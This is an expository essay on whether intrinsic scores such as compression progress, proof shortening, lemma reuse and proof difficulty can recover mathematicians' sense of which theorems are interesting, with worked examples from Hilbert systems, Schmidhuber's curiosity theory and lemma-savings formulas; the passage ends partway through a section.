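# Compression, proof shortening and lemma reuse as measures of mathematical interest

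## What it means to judge mathematics without mathematicians

An intrinsic proxy for mathematical interest is a score that a program can compute from statements, proofs and the links between them, with no human judgment as input. People who build programs that explore mathematics want such a score because almost all provable statements are worthless to mathematicians, and a program that cannot filter them out will spend its time on them. Mathematicians filter them out by taste, which here means the judgments they use to choose what to state, prove, name, teach and cite. Whether any intrinsic proxy recovers something like that taste is an open question.

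The difficulty is about as old as automated proof. In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon completed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems of elementary logic. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) describes the program's behaviour and contrasts it with a much cruder hypothetical procedure, the British Museum algorithm, which lists the axioms, then everything that follows from them in one step, then in two, and so on. With unlimited time this procedure would reach every theorem, but in an order unrelated to how interesting the theorems are.

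*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives a small calculation that shows how quickly uninteresting theorems multiply. Joining every pair of k proved statements with AND gives roughly k² new ones. Repeating the step on the results gives about k⁴, then k⁸, and after j rounds about k to the power 2^j. Ten statements therefore lead to about 10³² after five rounds, all true but adding nothing new. Human mathematics occupies a very small part of this space, and Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman ask whether any condition on the web of deductions alone could identify that part, without appealing to what the statements mean to us. They do not assume that one could, and they compare mathematics to the history of life, where natural law constrains a great deal and accident still decides much of the rest.

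Gangloff (2026) argues in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that pure mathematics aims at a minimal framework of concepts from which the rest of mathematics can be rebuilt, and that a result is interesting if it merits a place in that framework. One might be able to measure this.

### Proofs, lemmas and lengths

A formal system is a fixed language with axioms and inference rules, in which a machine can check every proof. An axiom is a statement assumed without proof. An inference rule specifies which new statements follow from earlier ones. A proof is a list of statements ending with the theorem, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier statements by an inference rule.

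Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, work in a Hilbert system, a very spare kind of formal system, for the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not". It has three axioms and a single rule. The proof below needs two of the axioms:

- Ax1: A → (B → A)
- Ax2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

The arrow means "if … then". The letters stand for any formulas at all, so each axiom is really a template. The rule, modus ponens, allows one to write Y once the proof contains both X and X → Y. Here is the whole proof that if A, then A:

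1. A → ((A → A) → A). This is Ax1 with A → A in place of B.
2. (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)). This is Ax2 with A → A in place of B and A in place of C.
3. (A → (A → A)) → (A → A). Modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2.
4. A → (A → A). This is Ax1 with A in place of B.
5. A → A. Modus ponens, from lines 4 and 3.

The proof is five lines long, or 41 symbols counting only letters and arrows. The statement has three symbols, so its proof-to-statement ratio, the length of a result's proof divided by the length of its statement, is nearly 14. That is high for something so obvious, and it is partly due to the formal system. In natural deduction, another standard system, one assumes A and immediately concludes A → A. A measure based on proof length therefore depends on the choice of formal system as well as on the theorem.

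Suppose a later proof needs B → (A → A). Ax1 gives (A → A) → (B → (A → A)), and modus ponens then gives B → (A → A), provided that A → A is available. This takes seven lines from scratch, but three if A → A is already stored under a name. A lemma is a proved result kept for use in other proofs, and a library is a stored collection of definitions and proved results that later proofs may use by name. The three lines are the proof's wrapped length, its size as written, where a named item counts once. Expanding every named item down to primitives gives the proof's unwrapped length, which here is seven lines. Because A is a template letter, the stored lemma also covers (A → B) → (A → B) and everything else of that shape.

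Definitions shorten statements in the same way. Ota and colleagues build all their formulas from the arrow and ⊥, a symbol for falsity, and treat "A if and only if B", or A ↔ B, as an abbreviation. Its three symbols expand to eleven. Description length, the number of symbols or bits needed to write something down, therefore depends on the language used. Adding ↔ to the language shortens many descriptions without adding any new logic.

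Mathematicians can check their work with a proof assistant, a program that accepts definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and verifies each step. Lean is one such program. A community of contributors writes its main library, Mathlib, which supplies much of the evidence about how human-built mathematics is structured.

### Why the rules do not supply a goal

The rules of chess and Go determine who has won as well as which moves are legal. This suits the games to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. The designer gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the program can improve by playing against itself without ever seeing a human game. Formal systems have no equivalent of a win. Their rules determine whether line 5 above follows from lines 3 and 4, but nothing in the rules or axioms bears on whether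 A → A was worth a five-line proof.

Ota and colleagues turn proving into a game with a stack of formulas and four moves. Three of the moves each put an axiom on the stack, and the fourth applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. The game succeeds for a goal g when the stack holds only g. Logic fixes every part of this game except g. The researchers specify no numerical reward and draw each g from the theorems their program has already happened to prove, but they could have chosen goals another way. Even in this small game, there are 1,024 strings of five moves and about a trillion of twenty, though not all of them are legal.

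A program that took solving open problems as the goal of mathematics would still rely on human taste, because people posed those problems for reasons of their own. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports an October 2026 lecture at Caltech in which Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends.

### More results than readers

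The question has become practical because AI now produces mathematics faster than people can read it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and the company released Lean versions of many of the proofs.

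Machines can do some of the checking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, three proofs had already been removed and fourteen more had needed repairs. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, which is a real worry. In a study described in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution.

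Even if every certificate were in order, a mathematician with a free month would not know which of the 722 manuscripts to read. In a very angry paper, *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that releases on this scale are certain to overwhelm the finite supply of human attention. They would not welcome a better score as the remedy, because they think a theorem becomes credible only when people have read it, criticized it and absorbed it into their work. Gangloff similarly observes that agents produce conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them, but concludes that selection is now the bottleneck and that we should try to learn how to do it.

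The OpenAI release is an imperfect example because the model worked on open problems that had already interested somebody, so much of the selection was already based on human taste. A program that made up its own questions would have no such filter.

### Four families of proxy

The intrinsic proxies that researchers have tried fall into four families:

- Compression: a definition or theorem scores by how much it shortens the description of the mathematics known so far.
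- Proof shortening: a theorem scores by the length it removes from the proofs of other theorems.
- Reuse: a result scores by the number of later proofs that call on it.
- Difficulty for the current prover: a statement scores for being provable but hard, as when Ota and colleagues choose for their library theorems that the program has proved before and cannot reliably prove again.

Reuse, proof shortening, compression and difficulty can give the same theorem very different scores. Suppose n later proofs need A → A. Its reuse score is n. Each use replaces five lines with one, so its proof-shortening score is 4n. A compression score must also count the five lines of the library entry, which leaves 4n − 5, a small loss if the lemma is used once and a gain if it is used at least twice. Its difficulty score drops towards zero as soon as the prover has learned the five steps, however many later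 proofs need the result.

Gangloff lists several proxies in use for mathematical interest, including compression gain, usage counts, the proof-to-statement ratio and surprisal. Gangloff remarks that each captures part of what people mean by interest but has obvious counterexamples when used alone. Surprisal measures how improbable a statement is under a language model. It is doubtful whether this measure is intrinsic, because the model has usually learned its probabilities from human writing.

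### Rules written by hand: AM and HR

The first discovery programs relied on their programmers' sense of what was interesting. Barkeshli and colleagues count AM and HR among the famous early ones. Douglas Lenat wrote AM in the mid-1970s. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly to do with sets, and used some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to form new concepts, find examples and score how interesting the results were. AM kept a list of possible tasks ranked by priority and worked on the top one. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. For the function that counts a number's divisors, the extreme cases include the numbers with just two divisors, which are the primes. AM, which did not prove any of its conjectures, found the primes this way and went on to conjecture that every number factors into primes in only one way.

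How much credit AM deserves for this is hard to say. Lenat knew number theory before he wrote the rules, and a fondness for extreme cases is just the sort of habit that a mathematical education instils. He and John Seely Brown later pointed to a second source of help. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and Lisp lies so close to elementary mathematics that a small random change to one sensible definition often produced another. (This is the dependence on language again, this time working in the program's favour.)

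HR, which Simon Colton developed from the late 1990s and named after Hardy and Ramanujan, is a more mixed case. It built new concepts from old ones with a small set of general production rules, made conjectures from patterns in the examples, and passed them to a separate theorem prover. Several of its measures of interest would count as intrinsic proxies, including the complexity of a definition and the difficulty of a proof for the prover. But the user steered the search by choosing how much weight to give each measure. It turned out that mathematicians had already defined one of HR's better-known concepts, the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 9 is refactorable because it has three divisors and is divisible by 3.

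An author who adjusts a program's rules or weights until its output looks like good mathematics has put personal taste into the program, so the output can be expected to reflect that taste. Intrinsic proxies are meant to avoid this, but they can only partly succeed because someone still has to choose the axioms, the language and the score.

### Three tests

A proxy therefore has to be checked against human taste from outside. The obvious test is whether a system that starts from bare axioms and is guided by the proxy rediscovers results that people already value. Ota and colleagues do a version of this with human-written problems that they keep out of the training. But an exhaustive search, such as the British Museum algorithm, would also pass given enough time, so the number of selections matters. Thirty known theorems among a hundred selections would be good evidence of taste, while thirty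 among a million would be evidence only of computing power. Barkeshli and colleagues accordingly require a discovery agent to select a small number of its proposals as discoveries and give reasons for the selection, and they want independent criteria to validate the choice.

A proxy can also be tested without any discovery, by taking existing theorems and checking whether it ranks those singled out by mathematicians above the rest. Gangloff does this on Mathlib, where contributors mark certain theorems as the main results of a file, curated lists link to others, and some have names, such as Fermat's little theorem. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a singled-out result above one that was not singled out; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a file has one main result and four other theorems, and the score places one of the four above the main result, the AUROC for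 that file is 0.75. A high AUROC would show agreement with a particular community, and Gangloff warns that people in one culture may agree because they have learned together to value the same things.

The remaining test is whether the output helps anyone else. Ota and colleagues give their program's theorems to large language models as lemmas and measure whether the models then prove more. This test is harder to pass by accident than rediscovery, and it doesn't require anyone to judge what is interesting. However, it measures usefulness, which overlaps with interest but is not the same. For example, A → A is a handy lemma in a Hilbert system, but no one would consider it a major result in logic. Using people instead of language models brings the test closer to measuring taste, but it is slow because mathematicians need time to take up a result and use it.

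## Interest defined as compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he argues that data of any kind are interesting to an observer for as long as the observer is learning to describe them more briefly. He applies this definition to babies, physicists, composers and comedians as well as to pure mathematicians. He calls an unusually large reduction in description length a discovery. For example, Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write and shortens the record of every falling apple.

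The definition needs a learner with a memory and a model. The memory holds everything that the learner has observed and done. The model is a program that predicts as much of this history as it can, so the learner only has to store the model and a note of where its predictions fail. Compression progress is the drop in this total when the learner improves its model, and Schmidhuber uses it as the reward:

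r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here t is the time step, r(t+1) is the reward at step t+1, and h(≤t+1) is the history through that step. The old model is p(t) and the improved one is p(t+1). C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to write down h using p. This includes the bits for p itself, because otherwise a model that stored the whole history would count as a perfect explanation of it. Both terms use the same history. If the old model were tested on the old history and the new model on the new one, a learner could lose reward just because the new history takes more bits to write down.

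A learner soon stops making compression progress in a dark room, where it can predict everything it will see, and it makes none in front of a screen of white noise, which it can never learn to predict. Schmidhuber's first curious program, in 1990, was rewarded for prediction errors. This fails when there is noise, because the errors never stop. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvements in prediction. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, illustrates the difference with a world of red boxes, each containing a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes full of noise. A learner that seeks compression progress comes to open the red boxes and ignore the blue ones.

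### A hundred squares

Suppose a learner stores the first hundred square numbers, from 1, 4 and 9 up to 10000, item by item. This takes 358 digits and 99 commas, or 457 symbols. The learner then notices that the gaps between neighbouring squares are smaller than the squares. The list 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 199 takes 344 symbols, and one more symbol, say Σ, can stand for "form the running totals", which makes 345. The reward is the number of symbols saved, 457 − 345 = 112. The learner later finds the rule and writes n*n,n=1..100, which takes 12 symbols and earns a further reward of 345 − 12 = 333.

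After that, further squares give no compression progress. The learner can add the next one by changing 100 to 101 while keeping its model the same, so the subtraction gives zero. A hundred numbers drawn at random from the same range would give zero from the start, since almost certainly no rule for them is shorter than the list.

The rewards depend on the learner. Someone who already knew the rule would get nothing from the list, and a learner without multiplication might stop at 112. A short program computes all the digits of π, but they are noise to a learner that only looks for statistical patterns in the preceding few digits, because it will never do better than guessing.

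Schmidhuber accepts this and measures the value of an experience by the observer's progress rather than by the object. His measure therefore changes as the observer learns, which he considers an advantage over EURISKO, Lenat's successor to AM, whose preprogrammed measure of interest became less and less appropriate as the program built new concepts.

This is a good reply if the aim is to keep a program exploring, but less good if the aim is to recover mathematical taste. Mathematicians still teach Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes long after they have stopped learning from it. Compression progress could explain a student's excitement at the proof, but not the teacher's settled opinion that it matters. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that humans and current AI systems learn in very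 different ways and start from different knowledge, so what brings progress to one need not bring it to the other. They accept that general intelligences might eventually come to share a sense of interest. Until then, a program that followed the theory perfectly might develop a taste that mathematicians would not recognise.

### Mathematicians and shorter proofs

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, described the creativity of pure mathematicians as a by-product of the drive for compression progress. A year later he remarked that mathematicians find beauty in a simple proof that is short in their formal language. He distinguishes beauty from interest. Something is beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it briefly now, and interesting if the description is getting shorter. A familiar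 two-line proof is therefore beautiful but not interesting, while a sprawling argument is interesting to someone who is beginning to simplify it.

Schmidhuber also allows for discoveries that don't depend on the outside world. A program that can act on its own memory might invent number sequences that obey laws it did not know before, and he counts these as mathematical discoveries. His evidence that people work this way is thin. He cites a study of human visual attention but calls the rest anecdotal. He proposes an experiment in which people would learn to anticipate patterned sequences of events and rate their enjoyment, to see whether it peaks when their predictions improve fastest. This would fairly test the general theory, but not whether it applies to theorems.

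Under this formula, the compressor must be able to reproduce the entire history word for word, including the old proof, so a shorter proof of the same theorem saves nothing unless it also reveals some pattern in the old one. To credit the shorter proof directly, the formula would have to measure how well the learner can now prove the theorem rather than how well it can describe what it has already seen.

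### The simplest problem not yet solved

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) makes roughly this change. PowerPlay is a scheme for training a problem solver on tasks that it invents for itself. It starts from a solver and a list of tasks the solver can already do, then searches for a new task together with a modification of the solver. The old solver must be unable to do the new task, and the modified solver must be able to do both the new task and everything on the list. PowerPlay then adds the task to the list and begins again.

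In PowerPlay, the "simplest" new task is the one the search finds first. In one version, the search runs through candidate programs, each of which proposes a task, alters the solver and checks the result. A program of L bits gets a share of the time proportional to 2 to the power −L, and the time limit keeps doubling until a candidate succeeds. A 10-bit program gets 1,024 times as much time as a 20-bit one, so the first task and solver change to succeed are usually short to write and quick to check. The new task may be to do an old one in less time or space, so a shorter proof of a known theorem can count as progress. Whether PowerPlay improves an old solution or solves a new problem depends only on which is easier at that moment.

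Schmidhuber compares this with Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a consistent axiom system of sufficient power always leaves some true statement unprovable. Adding that statement as a new axiom gives a stronger system. If the solver is a theorem prover, each round of PowerPlay likewise keeps the old theorems provable and makes a new one provable. The comparison is rather loose because, when the axioms stay fixed, "unprovable" only means that the current prover cannot find a proof within its limits, even if one exists.

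PowerPlay filters out one kind of trivial theorem. Once the solver has a general method for joining two proofs, it can already prove every statement made by linking known theorems with AND, so none of these count as new tasks. The British Museum algorithm has no such filter. But PowerPlay takes the easiest of the remaining tasks, and the easiest theorem that the solver can't yet prove may be pointless. Schmidhuber lists this greedy choice among the drawbacks, since a run of easy tasks can delay the hard ones, though he expects a solver of limited size to run out of easy tasks soon. He also suggests inserting outside goals at regular intervals to push the system in a direction that people can understand. That may well be sensible, but the system's goals would then depend partly on human taste.

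### Why description length alone cannot rank theorems

The theoretical limit of compression for a string x is its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that, on some fixed general-purpose computer, prints x and stops. No program can compute K(x) for every x, because that would require checking whether any shorter program prints x and stops, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop.

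Schmidhuber argues that compression progress can still be computed, because the learner needs only the description lengths that its own model achieves, which are upper estimates of the true minimum. A limited learner will therefore miss some patterns and will not be drawn to them. This addresses the objection about computability, but it makes the score depend even more on the choice of learner.

Defining interest as compression progress has a further problem in mathematics, which a better compressor would not solve. If a formal system has finitely many axioms and rules, as the Hilbert system does, a short program like the British Museum algorithm will eventually print every theorem. The program therefore describes the whole set of theorems before anyone has proved anything. Adding a theorem to the axioms leaves that set unchanged and makes the description longer by the length of the theorem,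 whether it is A → A, which adds three symbols, or the most celebrated theorem of the subject.

Including the proofs does not help, because the same program can run until it finds a proof of any provable statement, so a proof adds almost nothing to the shortest description of its theorem. Comparing the complexity of single statements does not help either, because that mostly reflects how long and regular the text is, and a pointless statement can be shorter than Fermat's Last Theorem.

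Time is what these descriptions leave out. The enumerating program is short but hopelessly slow, and people value theorems partly because theorems spare them the search. Schmidhuber gives a version of his measure that takes this into account. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

C(p, h) = l(p) + log τ(p, h)

Here l(p) is the length of p in bits and τ(p, h) is the number of steps p takes to produce h. With logarithms to base 2, shortening p by one bit counts as much as halving its running time.

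The four-move proof game of Ota and colleagues can be used to calculate a lemma's value on this measure. A proof of 21 moves is one of 4²¹ strings, or about 4.4 trillion. A blind search through them counts as about 42 bits, ignoring the few steps it takes to check each string. Storing the proof, at two bits a move, would also take 42 bits. Suppose that 11 of the 21 moves derive a lemma, and that the program stores the lemma and can put it on the stack as a fifth kind of move. The proof is now 11 moves long, and the search covers 5¹¹ strings, about 49 million, which counts as 25.5 bits. The lemma saves 16.5 bits of searching but takes 22 bits to store, so it adds 5.5 bits overall if only one theorem needs it and saves 11 bits if two do.

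However, the gain depends on counting a separate search for each theorem. A single search through all strings of 21 moves would find both theorems, and the measure would count its 42 bits only once. Adding the lemma would then cause a net loss of 5.5 bits, however many theorems needed it. So the measure has to include time, but the choice of how to count it can determine whether a lemma has any value. One simple choice is to count the length of each proof separately, which leads towards scoring a theorem by its usefulness for other proofs.

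In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed another way of using time, called logical depth. An object's logical depth is roughly the time that a shortest or nearly shortest program takes to produce it. A random string is shallow because its shortest program just prints it. A row of zeros is also shallow, because its short program runs quickly. A deep object has a short description, but producing the object from it takes a lot of computing. This idea applies to theorems only if the object includes the proof, since a program can print the statement alone right away. Even then, a deep object may not be interesting, as with the trillionth decimal digit of π, which takes a lot of work to establish but which almost nothing in mathematics depends on.

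### Predicting progress before it happens

Another drawback of compression progress for a program that explores mathematics is that it scores a result only after the learner has learned from it. A program with a thousand conjectures cannot work through all of them to find out which were worth the effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise this objection themselves and extend it to other measures of learning progress. They propose defining interest as the compression progress a learner can expect in future, and then ask whether past progress helps predict it.

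In their set-up, B is the learner's compressed record of the past, o is a new object, and x is the string that joins them. The object may look random to the learner and only add length. It may have a pattern of its own. Or B and o may be related so that one makes the other shorter, the case that interests them most. A theorem from which a dozen old results each follow in one line would be an example of this last case.

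They then define K^r(x) as the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. When r is small, the shortest program contains x and prints it. As r grows, K^r(x) falls towards K(x), and each drop is a breakthrough that the extra steps make possible. Given the values up to some r, the learner tries to predict whether K^r(x) will drop again.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber use a related curve in their proofs. We can describe a string x by first describing a set of strings that contains it and then giving its position in the set. If x has 1,000 bits and the set is all strings of that length, the position takes 1,000 bits. Suppose the learner notices that every bit of x occurs twice in a row. The set of such strings takes slightly longer to describe, but the position now takes only 500 bits, so the total drops by nearly 500. A set that takes one more bit to describe but is half the size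 leaves the total unchanged, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber do not count it as a drop.

The result concerns a quantity called the stagnation length, t − m̂, where m̂ is the complexity in bits of the set that brought the last drop and t is the complexity up to which the learner has searched since. The probability of any further drop is about 2 to the power −(t − m̂), with a correction in the exponent that grows only with the logarithm of the length of x. Ignoring the correction, ten more bits without a drop make another one about a thousand times less likely. The expected future saving shrinks in the same way. The number and size of earlier drops make almost no difference, although many practical systems rely on the size of the latest improvement.

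Expected progress depends heavily on the distribution the objects come from. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider three. Under the length prior, objects arise as if someone typed them at random. Under the algorithmic prior, they arise as if they were the outputs of randomly typed programs, which makes hidden patterns much more common. Suppose the best description so far takes 1,000 bits and the learner has looked up to t = 200. If the description length drops again, its expected final value is about 998 bits under the length prior and about 600 under the algorithmic prior. Another drop is also about 800 times more likely under the algorithmic prior, so the expected saving is roughly 160,000 times as great. The third distribution, the speed prior, also penalises long running times, and under it the expected future saving is close to zero.

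These results rest on running times that no computer will ever reach. To convert one curve into the other, Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure time by the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a k-bit program can run before stopping and grows faster than any computable function. They therefore tested the idea on a small scale by running every program up to a certain length in three very simple systems that can in principle compute anything: about 120 million rule sets for rewriting strings, 34 million starting states of a cellular automaton called Rule 110, and 2.3 billion programs in a minimal language called Brainfuck. Each program ran for at most 100,000 steps. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last progress grew, and the speed prior gave less pessimistic results than in the theory. This is decent evidence for the general pattern,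 but the programs were tiny and none dealt with theorems.

Mathematics could easily be an exception. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that if a learner knows that a string represents a mathematical proof, it might do better with a prior that favours deep objects and steady progress across many drops. They also expect the whole history of progress to matter in highly structured domains, not just how recent the last step was. They did not construct such a prior for mathematics. The obvious way to build one would be to study how past problems were solved, but the records mostly cover problems that mathematicians had already judged worth working on.

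## A theorem's value measured by the proofs it shortens

A theorem can also be valuable because it shortens the proofs of other statements, whether or not any learner finds it new. *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) proposes a training objective that favors a library of theorems that takes few bits to store and from which many provable statements can be reached in a few steps. Under this objective, a new theorem is useful to the extent that adding it improves the library.

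Let M be the set of all statements that follow from the chosen axioms. The program's state S is a graph of everything it has derived, with links from each statement to the ones it came from. The statements in S labeled "theorem" form the set T(S). Later proofs may start from these theorems but not from the intermediate lines of old proofs. A new theorem t is useful if the enlarged set T(S) ∪ {t} compresses M well, which means that a prover can derive many statements outside S from that set within a fixed number of steps.

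If the measure didn't count the bits needed to store theorems, the best library would contain everything. Counting them also means that a library gains nothing by joining a hundred theorems into one with AND, because the result takes about as many bits as the hundred did. An ugly variant of a known theorem also adds nothing if it is no shorter and no more helpful.

Bengio and Whitammer put this mostly in words. One way to write it as a formula is:

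V(t) = Σ w(s) · [d(s, T) − d(s, T ∪ {t})] − λ · b(t)

Here T is the current library and the sum runs over the statements s in M. The shortest proof of s from T has d(s, T) steps, and b(t) is the number of bits needed to store t. The weight w(s) sets how much s counts, and λ sets how many steps one bit of storage is worth.

Nobody can calculate this, because finding d(s, T) means finding a shortest proof, and the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Often a program can't determine whether s belongs in the sum either, because once a consistent system contains enough arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it is provable.

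The weights are also a problem because M is infinite. If every statement counted equally, even A → A would have infinite value, because it shortens the proofs of B → (A → A), C → (B → (A → A)) and so on without end. Barkeshli and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they try to count a statement's connections to the rest of mathematics. The weights would have to shrink very fast as statements get more complex, and the researchers doubt this would differ much from ignoring every statement above a certain size.

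The weights also determine which mathematics the program compresses. Almost all of M is worthless to mathematicians, so a library that shortens the proofs of typical members of M may contain nothing they care about. Weights that favour the statements people study would fix this, but the score would then depend on human taste.

Bengio and Whitammer accept that their objective is "too expensive to compute directly" and suggest estimating it from how, and how often, proofs use a theorem. They compare this to neural network training, which works with rough estimates of the right adjustment as long as the errors roughly average out. It is less clear that the errors would average out for theorems, because an existing library contains the proofs that people chose to write. Another suggestion is to train a learner on the library and test how well it guesses whether unseen statements are provable,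 for example statements from a held-out part of Mathlib.

The objective is meant to work without human labels of interest, but Bengio and Whitammer recommend pre-training the learner on theorems that people already find interesting. They know that a Go program has learned from self-play alone, but they expect pre-training to make learning more efficient. They also leave the choice of axioms to people. If a program trained this way came to agree with mathematicians about which theorems are interesting, it would be hard to say whether the objective or the pre-training was responsible.

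### Counting the steps that a lemma saves

In a finite library the uses are easy to count. The compression score of A → A, 4n − 5 for n uses, is an instance of a general formula. If a lemma has a proof of m steps and later proofs use it k times, at one step a call, they need km steps without it and m + k with it. The saving is:

km − (m + k) = (k − 1)(m − 1) − 1

A lemma used once therefore adds one step, however long its proof is. A 2-step lemma used 1,000 times saves 2,000 − 1,002 = 998 steps, while a 500-step theorem used twice saves only 1,000 − 502 = 498. Swapping the proof length m and the number of uses k doesn't change the saving, so a 2-step lemma used 500 times also saves 498 steps.

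The formula favours routine facts. Proofs in every subject use x + 0 = x, whereas only a few specialised results may ever use a deep theorem. It also gives a step that any student could supply the same weight as one that took a century to find. A theorem that no later proof uses scores −m, so the greatest theorem in a library could easily have the lowest score.

Wernhard and Zombori (2025), in *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, calculate a similar score for Metamath, another formal language with a large library. They remove a lemma, paste its proof in wherever other proofs use it, and see how much the library grows. A lemma with *a* hypotheses and a proof of size *s* that is used *r* times usually saves *r*(*s* − *a*) − *s*. The *a* is subtracted because each use has to include proofs of the hypotheses with or without the lemma. Citing a lemma adds nothing to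 the size in this version, so a lemma without hypotheses that is used once scores 0 rather than −1. Even so, in the core of Metamath's main library, 12% of the theorems that other proofs use have negative scores, so people evidently keep some lemmas for reasons other than length. Wernhard and Zombori think some lemmas that save little or nothing are there to break up a long proof.

Bengio and Whitammer's suggestion that useful theorems are also surprising offers one possible correction. If the learner gave t a probability P before seeing a proof, the surprise of t is −log₂ P bits. A fact the learner was 99% sure of scores about 0.01 bits, and one it gave a 1 in 1,000 chance scores about 10. This would rank x + 0 = x much lower. However, a numerical coincidence can be very surprising but useless, so surprise would have to be used alongside the saving.

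One could also subtract the difficulty a lemma adds to choosing each step. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that each new lemma shortens proofs but gives the prover another option at every step. If all options are equally likely, choosing among 1,000 of them takes about 10 bits, and a 1,001st adds 0.0014 bits to each choice. Over a million steps of proof this comes to about 1,440 bits, so the lemma has to save roughly 145 steps to offset the addition. This test would exclude lemmas that are only minor conveniences, but the 2-step lemma, which saves 998 steps, would pass easily.

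A different kind of correction is based on where the uses lead. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that an important statement may be a hub, with many connections that eventually lead to other important statements, or a bottleneck that joins two fields, as in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A bottleneck might be very important despite having very few uses. Applying the hub idea requires some prior estimate of which statements are important.

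### What happens when the lemmas go

The savings formula scores one lemma at a time, so it can miss most of the savings from lemmas that build on one another. Suppose that a property P holds of 0 and passes from every number x to x + 1. We can prove that P holds of 1,048,576 by applying the second fact 1,048,576 times. We can also apply it twice to prove that P passes from x to x + 2, apply that lemma twice to get from x to x + 4, and so on. This takes twenty lemmas of two steps each and one final step, for a total of 41. Each lemma before the last has m = 2 and k = 2, so it saves 4 − 4 = 0 steps. Deleting any one of these nineteen lemmas leaves the total unchanged, but deleting all twenty raises it from 41 steps to more than a million.

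So the savings of single lemmas do not add up to the saving of the whole set. The Shapley value, game theory's standard way to divide joint credit, would average what each lemma saves over all the orders in which the lemmas could be added. But n lemmas have 2ⁿ possible subsets, which rules out an exact calculation for any real library.

Proof theorists have studied the removal of lemmas since 1935, when Gerhard Gentzen introduced the sequent calculus, a formal system that handles lemmas with the cut rule. This rule combines a proof of a lemma C with a proof of the goal that assumes C into a proof of the goal. Gentzen showed how to convert any proof in pure logic into one with no cuts, a process called cut elimination. Apart from the particular values filled in, every formula in a cut-free proof is part of the theorem or its assumptions, so the proof cannot use an idea that appears in neither.

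Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, notes that rewriting a proof as a tree, where each line can be used only once, may make it exponentially longer, as happens with the chain of twenty lemmas. Cut elimination, which removes lemmas from a proof, may lengthen it by more than any elementary function, that is, by more than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov each found families of theorems for which such growth is unavoidable.

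It comes from lemmas about more complicated properties. Let P₁(x) mean that, for every y, if P holds of y then it also holds of y + 2^x. P₁ holds of 0, because 2⁰ is 1 and P passes from y to y + 1. P₁ also passes from x to x + 1, because adding 2^x twice is the same as adding 2^(x+1). P₁ therefore meets the same two conditions as P, so one can define P₂ from P₁ in the same way, then P₃ and so on, each with the same few steps of proof. Repeating this six times proves that P₆ holds of 0. It follows that P₅ holds of 1, P₄ of 2, P₃ of 4, P₂ of 16, P₁ of 65,536, and P itself of 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. A cut-free proof has to reach that number one step at a time.

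This is good evidence that much of mathematics would be out of reach without lemmas. It is weaker evidence about which lemmas are interesting, because P can be any property that meets the two conditions, even a very dull one.

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced an even larger effect, which comes from moving to a stronger system. He compared arithmetic with systems that also deal with sets of numbers, sets of such sets, and so on. Going up one level makes new statements provable and also shortens the proofs of some statements that were already provable. For any computable function f, some theorem provable in both systems has a proof of length L in the higher one but no proof as short as f(L) in the lower one.

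A lemma cannot do this, because pasting its proof back in adds at most m steps per call. A new axiom has no proof to paste. If a program could choose its own axioms, Bengio and Whitammer's objective would therefore reward it for adding powerful ones, most of all a contradiction, from which every statement follows in a few steps. Having humans choose the axioms prevents this.

### Short statements with long proofs

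A savings score depends on how a theorem is used, and a new theorem has no uses yet. The proof-to-statement ratio, which was 41/3 for A → A, avoids this problem because a program can calculate it as soon as it has a proof. Barkeshli and colleagues call their version efficiency and base it on the shortest proof. They reason that quoting a simply stated theorem is more efficient than going through a complicated argument. They picture mathematics as a willow tree in which height stands for length of statement, and important theorems are leaves near the ground on branches that first climb high.

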